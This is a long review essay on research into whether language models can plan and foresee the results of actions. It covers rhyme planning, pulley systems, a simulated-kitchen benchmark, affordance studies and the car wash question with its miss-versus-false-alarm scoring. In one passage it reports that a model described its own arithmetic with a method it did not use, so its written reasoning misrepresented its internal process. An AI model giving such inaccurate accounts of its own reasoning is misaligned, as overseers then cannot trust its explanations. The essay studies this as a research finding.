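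The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of features, parts easier to interpret because each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a rhyme. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme. They also added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. The planned word also influenced earlier words, as when "rabbit" made the model more likely to write "like", which sets up a comparison.

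Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. Later results on other models are mixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that larger models began the second line with little planning, and that features that detected the approaching end of the line then helped them find a rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that editing the line break could change the rhyme in Google's Gemma2 9B but not in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

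*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probes alone could not have settled this, because they can find information that a model does not use. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the internal numbers there with numbers from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but it had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models still relied on the last word of the first line.

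The rhymes count against Newport's claim that the design of language models keeps them from looking ahead. They are less relevant to premise 3, because the model was preparing its own next words, not predicting what a rabbit would do. Another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples is closer to reasoning about an outcome. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. So the model can work out an intermediate fact without writing it down, then use it to reach an answer. Inferring that soup will wet the bag and that a wet bag will tear has a similar form, but the researchers did not test whether the model does this.

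### Pulleys that lift nothing

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested physical systems more directly, using pulleys as Hegarty had done with people. They asked models for a system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With a mechanical advantage of 4, for example, a person pulls a quarter as hard but pulls four times as much rope. The models read the computer code for drawing each diagram, which gives the position of every rope and pulley, instead of seeing the picture.

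In the first task, four models estimated the mechanical advantage of systems whose true values ranged from 1 to 5. They were right 23.1% to 26.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five values. Their estimates still tended to be higher when the true value was higher, mainly because the models counted pulleys. They largely ignored irrelevant details such as rope thickness and ceiling height. Counting pulleys is direct evaluation, and it roughly works because more pulleys usually mean a higher mechanical advantage, but it fails when a pulley only changes the rope's direction.

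In the second task, the models compared a working system with one made of the same parts scattered at random, and picked the working one 80.7% of the time. The third task was harder because the useless system's parts were connected, but in a way that transferred no force to the weight. The two models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were right 50.8% of the time on average, which is about chance. GPT-4o scored slightly above chance, but when the researchers swapped left and right, its success on a pair in one order did not predict its success in the other. They attributed its score to luck.

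Robertson and Wolff call the models' use of a world model brittle because the models could distinguish a working system from a heap of parts but could not follow the force along the rope. A plan with a fatal flaw often resembles their third task, in that everything appears to be in place but one connection doesn't work. Still, the study is weak evidence about what language models can do in general. The models it tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to judge each pulley system from drawing code, which few people could do without sketching it first.

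### A simulated kitchen

A model that cannot simulate an outcome in a single pass might still do so in writing. Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested how well this works for cooking in *SIMMER*. They built a symbolic kitchen, a program that represents a kitchen as lists of facts. It has 77 actions, 262 objects and about 46,800 possible interactions between them. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. For example, the cook must have empty hands to grab a chicken breast, and is holding it afterwards.

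The researchers gave six models 100 recipes, such as custard yogurt toast and red velvet cupcakes, and asked for a complete list of actions for each. The kitchen program then carried out each list. It recorded an immediate failure when an action was impossible, such as chopping before picking up the knife. It also recorded hidden failures, in which every action works but the result is bad. In one example, the cook slices raw chicken on a board and then prepares salad on the same board without washing it. The program tracks the contamination and reports it if someone is served the salad. Other hidden failures included using dirty eggs and leaving the oven on.

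The best model produced a plan without a failure for only 17 of the 100 recipes, and between 29% and 56% of the models' plans had a hidden failure. The scores partly reflect the kitchen's strict rules. The cook can hold only one thing at a time, and many of the immediate failures came from reaching for a second object. The study includes no scores for people, who might also forget that rule.

Lu and colleagues then tried two ways of improving the plans. In the foresight condition, they prompted the model to simulate each step before committing to it by checking what the cook is holding and which containers are open, predicting what the action will change, and looking for hazards. In the checklist condition, the model first wrote an ordinary plan. They then gave the plan back to the model with a list of things to check, including food safety and appliances left on, and the model corrected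 it once.

| Model | Hidden failures per plan: ordinary | Checklist | Foresight | Plans with no failure: ordinary | Checklist | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.11 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 13% | 35% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 11% | 44% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 17% | 27% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.23 | 1% | 2% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
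| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1.73 | 1.35 | 1.32 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Lu and colleagues report that foresight reduced hidden failures most for Claude Opus 4.6, by 72%, but the checklist reduced that model's hidden failures by 75%. The checklist also left slightly fewer of GPT-5.4's plans with a hidden failure, 14% against 17% with foresight. Foresight was much better at preventing immediate failures, so more plans were perfect with foresight than with the checklist. The checklist did little for the weaker models, and Gemini 3 Flash had more hidden failures after using it.

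### Simulation or attention to hazards

The foresight prompt told models to predict states and to check for particular hazards. Lu and colleagues tested the two instructions separately on GPT-5.4. Tracking states alone cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan and left hidden failures unchanged at 1.13. Checking for hazards alone cut hidden failures to 0.55 but hardly affected immediate ones. With both instructions, hidden failures fell to 0.34. Showing the model examples of hidden failures had cut them to 0.64.

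Attention to hazards therefore accounted for most of the reduction in hidden failures. A model can succeed as a predictor but fail as an evaluator if it correctly records that the chicken has been on the board but doesn't treat that as a problem. The further fall from 0.55 to 0.34 suggests that tracking states helps once the model knows what to look for, because it has to remember what the chicken touched many steps earlier. However, the experiment doesn't perfectly separate state tracking from attention to hazards, because the state check covered hands, containers and appliances but not contamination, and a model may have to predict what an action will do to say whether it is hazardous.

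Another problem with the comparison to ordinary plans is that, in the foresight condition, the researchers also set GPT-5.4 to reason at greater length and switched on extended reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the improvement may have come from longer reasoning of any kind. Both prompts also named hazards that the kitchen program would later check for, including touching ready-to-eat food with unwashed hands. The results show that models can avoid a danger when someone mentions it, which is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

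Two other methods gave GPT-5.4 the state of the kitchen after each action so that it could correct its plan. Immediate failures almost disappeared, but hidden failures rose to 1.91 and 1.98 per plan because the reports did not include the fact that the salad was contaminated.

SIMMER mostly tests planning, and someone who writes a bad plan may still recognise one. The checklist condition comes closest to testing judgement, since the model has to find faults in a finished plan. Lu and colleagues counted the failures left after the corrections, which gives some idea of how many faults the model missed, but they did not count the sound steps it wrongly objected to.

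### Plausible plans

The poor results for ordinary plans fit a view that the computer scientists Subbarao Kambhampati and Karthik Valmeekam have defended for several years. They argue that a language model produces a plausible plan by adapting patterns from its training text, without working out whether each step is possible. They recommend using models to suggest plans and a separate program to check them.

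*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length in writing, on puzzles about restacking blocks. In a disguised version of the puzzles, unrelated words replace the names of the actions and relations, but the rules stay the same. A solver that simulates by the rules should do equally well on both versions, but o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When given puzzles with no solution, it often produced a plan anyway, failing to recognise that no plan would work.

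Newer models have narrowed the gap. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. The models still did worse on disguised problems, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies. The remaining drop shows that familiar words help, which fits Kambhampati's account. But people also reason less well about unfamiliar material, and a model that solves many disguised problems must be using their rules in some way, so the drop doesn't show that the models only match patterns.

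A separate checking program can only use the information about the world that someone has given it. In SIMMER, one method had GPT-5.4 translate each recipe into a formal language for a conventional planner. The method failed on all 100 recipes because the translations did not capture the kitchen's implicit constraints.

### A robot that compares predicted results

Explicit simulation works in robotics, though so far on simple tasks. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, learned from over a million hours of internet video. Researchers then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effect of a robot arm's movements. As LeCun recommends, it predicts an abstract description of the next scene instead of a detailed picture.

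A person gives the program a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The program generates many possible movements, predicts the result of each, and rejects those whose predicted results are far from the goal. It repeats this with variations on the best movements, carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, and plans again. In laboratories that did not appear in the program's training data, the arm successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. Choosing each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a system that predicted detailed video.

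According to premise 2, this procedure is indispensable, but the arm still failed at least a fifth of the time. The tasks were short, and for picking up and placing an object, people had to supply pictures of both intermediate and final goals. The evaluator measured only the distance between the predicted scene and the goal. A language model has no built-in procedure for rejecting movements this way, but it can consider whether a kitchen is safe, which V-JEPA 2's score does not measure.

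### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Written reasoning is the most visible sign of simulation in a language model, but it may not be what produced the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, one pathway inside the model estimated the sum as roughly 92 while another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Similarly, GPT-4 chose the working system from Robertson and Wolff's pulleys but explained that this system had more pulleys, although both had three. A model could likewise reject the soup plan because "soup" and "paper bag" go badly together, and then write a convincing story about the bag splitting.

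Both of these explanations justified an answer, and the model gave the one about addition after answering. Text that comes before an answer can affect it, because the model reads that text as input. SIMMER offers some support for this, since telling GPT-5.4 to track states more than halved its impossible actions. But a model can also settle on an answer internally before it writes any reasoning, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that written reasoning often misrepresents the internal process.

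Researchers can test whether a model's written simulation produces its verdict by editing the simulation, just as they edited the Othello board and replaced Texas with California. Suppose a model rejects a plan to carry soup in a paper bag, writing that the soup will soak through the paper, and researchers change this to say that the bag has a waterproof lining and strong handles. If the model then accepts the plan, but still rejects it when they change only the bag's colour, its verdict depends on the state it wrote down. If it rejects the plan in both cases, the written simulation probably did not produce the verdict.

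## Judging what objects can do without a body

In a stronger form of the argument, a judge of plans needs a body as well as a model of how things change. Suppose Mike is walking into a freezing wind without a scarf. He could shield his face with a newspaper but not with a matchbook. On the embodied view, people can tell this because they have faces and hands and know what it is like to hold something up against the wind. They use embodied simulation, which reuses the brain's systems for perceiving and moving. If so, a language model should be unable to tell the two plans apart, however much it has read, because it has no body.

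The psychologist James Gibson introduced the word "affordance" for what an object lets a given body do. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. Many bad plans rely on an affordance the object doesn't have. The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world* argues that GPT-3 and GPT-4 cannot work out affordances on their own, such as which objects people can fold, because the models have no bodies.

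### Newspapers and matchbooks

Mike comes from an experiment by Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*. They think a reader links each phrase to a real object or a stored perception of one, works out what a person could do with that object (its affordances), and checks whether the affordances fit together into an action that achieves the goal. For example, a man can dry his feet with his shirt but not with his glasses. If the reader learns that the glasses are huge and carved from sponge, the same sentence about drying his feet with them makes sense.

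To test whether word statistics could do the same job, they used a program called Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA). Its creators had suggested that it might be a theory of all human knowledge acquisition. LSA starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each of about 37,000 passages, and compresses the table until every word has a list of some 400 numbers. The similarity of two words with lists *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them,

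cos *θ* = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is close to 1 for words that occur in similar contexts and close to 0 for unrelated words. LSA represents a sentence by averaging the lists for its words.

The researchers wrote 18 short stories like Mike's, each with three possible endings, and 24 students rated how sensible each ending was, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7. The table gives averages over all the stories. Its ratings come from the students who judged sensibility before anything else.

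| Object | In Mike's story | LSA similarity of ending to story | LSA similarity of object to goal word (such as "face") | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but usable | Newspaper | 0.42 | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Unusable | Matchbook | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.31 |
| Usual | Ski mask | 0.43 | 0.25 | 6.10 |

Glenberg and Robertson controlled for word use because readers could otherwise rely on it to choose between objects. If writers mentioned newspapers in the same contexts as faces more often than they mentioned matchbooks in those contexts, a reader could prefer the newspaper without considering its size. The similarity scores for usable and unusable objects were almost identical, so the students must have used something other than these word patterns. The researchers also chose uses that few people would have come across, so that students could not rely on a memory of someone wearing a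 newspaper as a scarf.

But this control limits what LSA's failure shows, because choosing sentences that LSA scored alike guaranteed that it would fail to separate them. LSA also ignores word order, so it gives "he used his shirt to dry his feet" and "he used his feet to dry his shirt" the same numbers. The students clearly knew something that LSA does not extract from text, but a better program might extract it from the same text.

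A second experiment ruled out the possibility that some objects simply sound odd by putting each object in both a sensible plan and a senseless one. For example, a floor tile makes sense when Kate gets down on her knees to scrape off beer stains, but not when she reaches up with a broom to remove gum, and the reverse is true of a ceiling tile. Students who rated sensibility first gave the sensible plans an average of 5.34 and the senseless ones 2.25, while LSA's scores were 0.31 and 0.30.

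Students also rated how easy each plan was to imagine. In the first experiment, these ratings correlated with the ratings of sensibility at 0.90 to 0.96. Such correlations would appear if people judge plans by imagining them, but also if they first notice that a plan makes sense and then find it easy to picture.

Glenberg and Robertson went further and argued that no program that works with arbitrary symbols could make these distinctions. They said a program that reasoned from facts would find some way to connect the matchbook with a covered face. Matchbooks are made of cardboard, a factory can recycle cardboard into newsprint, and newsprint can cover a face. But Mike is freezing now, so a program that kept track of time could reject that plan.

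They also considered a program that uses symbols to build a detailed image and checks whether the objects fit together. They objected that the judgment would then come from the image, not the symbols. But in saying so, they concede that a program could succeed if it learned to build something like the image. The Othello network in the previous section learned to represent a board from lists of moves alone, so a system trained on symbols can build a structure that nobody gave it.

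Curt Burgess, who helped create a similar program called HAL, published a critical reply, *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (2000). According to Glenberg and Robertson, he regarded HAL as a theory of what words mean that would need additions to explain how their meanings combine. Later language models do combine words, because they process each word in the context of others.

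### Later models

Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, tested BERT, a network that Google had trained to fill gaps in text. After further training on labelled examples, BERT judged whether an action goes with an object, such as wearing with boots. BERT scored 0.88 and a human expert 0.80 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with wrong yes and wrong no answers, but giving the most common answer for each action scored 0.82.

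A harder task did not name the object. For example, BERT had to judge whether something uses electricity, given only that someone plugs it in. Over all answers, BERT scored 0.37 and the expert 0.40. When rare and common properties counted equally, BERT scored 0.25 and the expert 0.67. The expert's scores are rough because they are based on only 50 questions per task.

Forbes and colleagues attribute this weakness to what people leave out of their writing, such as the fact that a house must be bigger than they are because they can walk inside it. BERT did no better on words that are common in text, and the researchers concluded that physical reasoning would require new designs rather than more data.

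Three years later, in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) used Glenberg and Robertson's 18 stories to measure how unexpected each object was to a language model. Their measure was surprisal, which is −log₂ *p* for a word the model gives probability *p*. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. BERT and its successor RoBERTa showed no reliable difference between usable and unusable objects. GPT-3, which has about 500 times as many adjustable numbers as BERT, gave the unusable ones higher surprisal. GPT-3 was also a text predictor but was trained on far more text, so its success is evidence against the conclusion that more data would not help.

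GPT-3 still fell short of people. Jones and colleagues collected new ratings from 123 students, each of whom saw only one version of each story. GPT-3's best measure explained 13% of the variation in the ratings for usable and unusable objects, while the label "usable" or "unusable" explained 34%. The label also improved predictions after they accounted for surprisal. They inferred that people use something beyond the word statistics these models had learned.

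This comparison puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage. People had chosen the labels using their own sense of what objects can do, so the labels were likely to agree with other people's ratings. Surprisal also measures how unexpected a word is, and a newspaper scarf is unexpected even though it works. Nobody asked GPT-3 whether a plan would work. Jones and colleagues also accept that GPT-3 might lack something other than a body, such as a workspace for intermediate results, and models that reason in writing now have something like one.

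*TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can judge which actions an object allows. For 2,368 combinations of a sentence and an object, people decided which of 15 actions the object allowed, including lifting, throwing and sitting on it. The sentence matters because someone can roll an apple from a tree but not an apple logo. Models including ChatGPT and Llama-3, tested without training on the task, scored below 55% accuracy, compared with about 88% for three untrained people on a sample. Adding pictures to the text helped only slightly.

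Accuracy can mislead here because most objects allow few of the actions. On average, an action was possible for 333 of the 2,368 combinations, or 14%. If each question counted equally, always answering no would score about 86%. A model that scored 55% would then have wrongly said yes to at least 31% of the questions, so its main fault would be accepting uses that don't work.

The annotators also had trouble deciding what counts as possible. Some asked whether people can throw kittens. A person's hands and strength allow it, so a judge who knows only about affordances has no reason to object. To reject the idea, the judge also needs an evaluator that treats harm to the kitten as bad.

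*Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying*, The Decoder's reprint of the Conversation article, reports that GPT-4 answered a new question wrongly. The model said that a cup with the bottom cut off would hold water better than a lightbulb with the bottom cut off. The cup would be an open tube, but the lightbulb, turned upside down, would be a small glass bowl. One example cannot give an error rate, but it shows how a slight change to a familiar object can mislead a system that relies on what the object is usually for.

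All these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to models from 2025 and 2026. The newer models in SIMMER often wrote plans in which the cook reached for something with a hand that was already full. This is only indirect evidence, because SIMMER mainly tested plan writing and had strict rules.

### Improbable or impossible

Surprisal measures only how unexpected something is, but judging a plan requires separating what is rare from what cannot work. For example, carrying soup home in a flask is probable, in a boot improbable, and in a sieve impossible. Carrying it home in a Tuesday is inconceivable, because the words don't describe an action. A model that relied only on how unusual a plan sounds would reject many good but original ones.

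*Is This Just Fantasy?*, a 2025 study, found that language models' internal representations separate probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, and that they track people's judgements about which events belong in which category. This is evidence that models trained on text can register more than how familiar a description is. As with the Othello probes, though, the model may not use this information when it judges a plan. Many bad plans also describe possible events. Pouring soup into a paper bag is possible, but it is a bad plan because the soup will soak through the bag.

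### Better knowledge or familiar questions

If newer models do better on these tests, one explanation is that text contains enough information about bodies. The people who wrote it had faces and hands, and they described how big, stiff, hot and heavy things are. A reader who knows the sizes of a matchbook and a face can reject Mike's plan by comparing them. Jones and colleagues cite a 2012 study that took a program based on word statistics and added people's descriptions of objects. The program then ranked the objects in Glenberg and Robertson's sentences as people do, with usual objects first, unusual but usable ones next and unusable ones last. It still had no body, so people's descriptions had supplied the information it lacked.

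Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022), in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, report on a workshop where Glenberg and Jones presented the GPT-3 results. One participant objected that people can judge events they could never take part in, such as the Moon falling into the Sun. Glenberg replied that people might reason by analogy with familiar events, such as ice melting in a hot drink. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the claim that a judge needs a body, because a language model can learn from text that ice melts in hot drinks and might draw the same analogy.

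A system without a physical body can also learn affordances, or what objects can do, from interactions. *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to predict how objects would move in a simulated world. Its internal representations then distinguished between affordances, including some it had not observed. This supports the view that predicting what happens is a good way to learn affordances.

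Scores may also have improved because models saw the questions in training. Glenberg and Robertson put their sentences online in 2000, and their article explains which plans make sense. Participants at the workshop worried that GPT-3 had seen these examples in training. Jones said there was no way to know, but that models had done worse on other tests when researchers removed the test examples from the training data. The risk is greater for later models, whose training data may also include the newer studies. A correct answer about the newspaper and the matchbook is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge an unfamiliar plan.

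A fair new test would use plans written after the models' training data ended and kept private until the test. The researchers would match good and bad plans for how strongly their words go together, using a better measure than LSA. Like the floor and ceiling tiles, each object should appear in both a good plan and a bad one, so that a model cannot succeed by learning which objects sound silly. Some pairs should differ only in a physical detail, such as whether the glasses are made of sponge, and others only in the person's body, such as whether an adult or a toddler has to lift the chair. Models and people should give verdicts on the same descriptions, and the researchers should count misses and false alarms separately.

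Even a perfect score from a language model would not show how people make these judgements. Jones and colleagues suggest testing this by limiting people's experience with the objects, or by giving them a second task that occupies the brain systems embodied simulation is supposed to use. If people then judged affordances less accurately, that would be evidence that they normally rely on their bodies, though a language model might still reach the same judgements another way.

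## Plans that fail on an unstated requirement

In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, which would have left him at the car wash without the car he wanted to wash. LeCun cites answers like this in support of premise 3.

Walking fails because the car has to be at the car wash. This is an unstated requirement, a condition that a plan must meet but that its description does not mention. Almost every plan has such requirements, because people who ask for advice leave out what they expect anyone to know. Many of the kitchen plans in SIMMER failed on unstated requirements.

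### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

A few days later, the company Opper put Kévin's question to 53 models. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that only 11 chose "drive". Opper then ran the question ten more times on every model. Five models answered "drive" every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), and 33 never did. "Drive" was the answer in 106 of these 530 runs (20%).

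The models that chose walking nearly always gave the same reasons: 50 metres is a short distance, and walking saves fuel. Some came close to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, correctly answered that the user should drive, but for a bad reason. It argued that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. When Opper repeated the question, Sonar made the same argument ten times but concluded each time that the user should walk.

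Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question with the same two options. Of these, 71.5% said "drive" and 28.5% said "walk". Only seven of the 53 models did better. Some people may have pressed a button without thinking, since nothing depended on their answer. But nearly all the respondents could have imagined arriving at a car wash on foot, so more than a quarter had the ability to foresee the problem and did not use it.

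### Whether the question is ambiguous

Jo (2026) notes in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that the question doesn't specify where the car is. If the car is already at the car wash, walking is right, but then Kévin could have offered to drive only if he had a second car. He might also have wanted to walk over first to check the queue. These readings are possible, though strained, and some people who answered "walk" may have had one in mind.

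The models' explanations don't suggest that they did, since they mostly discussed distance and fuel. Jo also tested a prompt that removed the ambiguity. He first asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with a distance of 100 metres, and it never said "drive". When he added that the user was at home and had a Honda Civic parked in the driveway, it said "drive" in 6 of 20 trials. Uncertainty about the car's location therefore explains at most some of the failures.

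### The right answer from a cautious habit

A model that says "drive" may have noticed that the car must be at the car wash. It may also have learned that driving is the safer answer to questions of this kind, since someone who drives can usually do whatever they could have done on foot. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, argue that the car wash question cannot separate these two models. (They are not the group that studied Othello.)

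Changing the errand separates a model that noticed the requirement from one that says "drive" out of cautious habit. If the user wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the car can stay at home, and walking is better for a short trip. The first model should switch to walking, while the second will still say "drive".

Li and colleagues therefore score models on pairs of questions. Let *p*ᴀ be how often a model chooses the cautious action, such as driving, when the requirement applies. Let *p*ʀ be how often it chooses the same action when the requirement has been removed. Selectivity is the difference,

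*S* = *p*ᴀ − *p*ʀ,

and balanced accuracy puts it on the scale of a test score:

*B* = (1 + *S*)/2.

A model that always outputs "drive" is correct on every question of the original kind. But its *p*ᴀ and *p*ʀ are both 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

The plan being judged in each pair is the tempting one, such as walking. Recommending walking when the car has to come along is a miss, so a model's miss rate is 1 − *p*ᴀ. Insisting on driving to buy a gift card is a false alarm, so *p*ʀ is its false alarm rate. Ordinary accuracy counts only the misses. It exceeds balanced accuracy by

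*p*ᴀ − *B* = ½ [*p*ʀ − (1 − *p*ᴀ)],

or half the difference between the false alarm rate and the miss rate. The usual way of testing models therefore flatters any model that errs mostly on the side of caution.

On the researchers' best set of questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had a *p*ᴀ of 1.00 and a *p*ʀ of 0.18. Human raters had 0.96 and 0.10. If one counts only the questions where the requirement applies, the model beats the people by 100% to 96%. Scored on pairs, it has

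*S* = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 and *B* = (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91,

while the people have

*S* = 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86 and *B* = (1 + 0.86)/2 = 0.93.

The people now come out slightly ahead, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### How far away the car wash has to be

If a model reasons that the car must be at the car wash, the distance should make no difference to its answer. Li and colleagues tested this by asking seven models about car washes at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They chose models whose internal probabilities anyone can read, and calculated

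*s* = ln(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive"),

which is positive when the model favours walking. For comparison, they asked the same models about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense if the café is near.

If the need to bring the car decided a model's answer, its score would be below zero, favouring driving, at every distance, and its curve would be flat. None of the seven models had such a curve. Each model's preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance, much as it did for coffee, and the need to bring the car only lowered the scores by a roughly constant amount. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 8.4 for coffee 10 metres away and 4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. A score of 4.9 still means odds of about 134 to 1 in favour of walking. The model first preferred driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash.

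GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, was the only one of the seven that favoured driving to the car wash at 100 metres. Its preference for walking was already weak, scoring only 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it favour driving. The car wash question alone would have made it look like the only model that understood the problem.

These scores reflect a model's immediate answer, since the researchers read the probabilities before the model had written anything. Written reasoning might have raised or lowered them. In Opper's test, where models had to give their reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" in only one of ten runs.

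Distance also influences models more for some requirements than for others. When Li and colleagues varied how far a heavy purchase had to be carried home, the curves again resembled the comparison curves, but the object's weight lowered them so much that four of six models chose correctly at every distance. Models can therefore give the right advice without treating the requirement as decisive.

### Couches, lamps and false alarms

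Li and colleagues then tested whether the same failure occurs elsewhere. They wrote 500 questions, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), in which something obvious favours one action but an unstated requirement may rule it out. The requirement can be that an object is present, the chosen means can do the job, a precondition holds, the business offers the service, a necessary step has been completed, or the business is open at the time.

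When a requirement applied, 14 models answered correctly 84.2% of the time on average. They did worst when the requirement was that an object be present, at 61.5%, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% for other kinds of requirement. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, average accuracy fell from 84.3% with a weak misleading cue to 70.0% with a strong one.

HOB includes questions with the requirement removed, such as the gift card errand, but these often differ from the originals in other ways. The researchers therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 closely matched pairs. In one scenario, a couch is too heavy to carry. Changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the problem and reverses the action people prefer. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the better action and it passed checks on confidence and wording. The car wash question failed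 this screening even after a rewrite, which is another reason not to rely heavily on that question alone.

The table gives results for six of the ten models the researchers tested in July 2026. The last column covers only scenarios in which an object must be present.

| Judge | Correct when the requirement applies (*p*ᴀ) | False alarms (*p*ʀ) | Selectivity (*S*) | *p*ᴀ when an object must be present |
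|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | not reported |

All ten models had more false alarms, where they chose the cautious action although the requirement didn't apply, than misses. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action in both versions of 19 scenarios, and never settled on the tempting action where the requirement applied. Misses were more common than false alarms only in scenarios where an object must be present, at 27% against 19% for the ten models together. For example, when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said "drive" only 46% of the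 time on average.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, and the comparison favours the humans. Their ratings decided which scenarios stayed in the set, so those they disagreed on had already been removed. The models also had to pick one of two options, although in conversation they could have asked where the car was.

False alarms often do less harm than misses. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but walking to get new tyres wastes the whole trip. A cautious adviser may therefore be right to accept some false alarms. But selectivity measures whether the adviser can tell the two cases apart, and a better judge could avoid both errors.

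Models can also raise false alarms when they judge somebody else's answer. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to grade answers to CORE-100 questions, including some that had been changed so that a requirement, such as needing a vehicle at a drive-through, no longer applied. When the instructions still named the old requirement, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers to these changed questions wrong. It graded everything correctly when the instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the reply. The misleading instructions partly caused the errors, but a user who mentions one worry about a plan could mislead a model in a similar way.

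### What prompting changed

Jo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered "drive" to the car wash question in 17 of 20 trials when a simple prompt told it to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those trials, and as getting the person there in the 3 failures. Jo concludes that the model already had the information it needed, and that writing down the goal first made it use that information.

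The order in which the model writes its reasoning and its answer seems to matter. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the same prompt worked in 100 of 100 trials on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jo then put the four steps inside the much longer instructions of a commercial interview coaching program, which included an instruction to lead with specifics. The success rate fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. In one reply, the model advised walking and only then worked through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there.

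Jo did not ask about gift cards, so we can't tell from his pass rates alone whether the prompt made the model more discerning or just more inclined to say "drive". Li and colleagues checked for this by trying three prompts on four models: think step by step, list the conditions the goal requires, and break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by more than chance could explain, and by only 0.04. For GPT-5.4, listing conditions left misses almost unchanged and raised false alarms by five percentage points.

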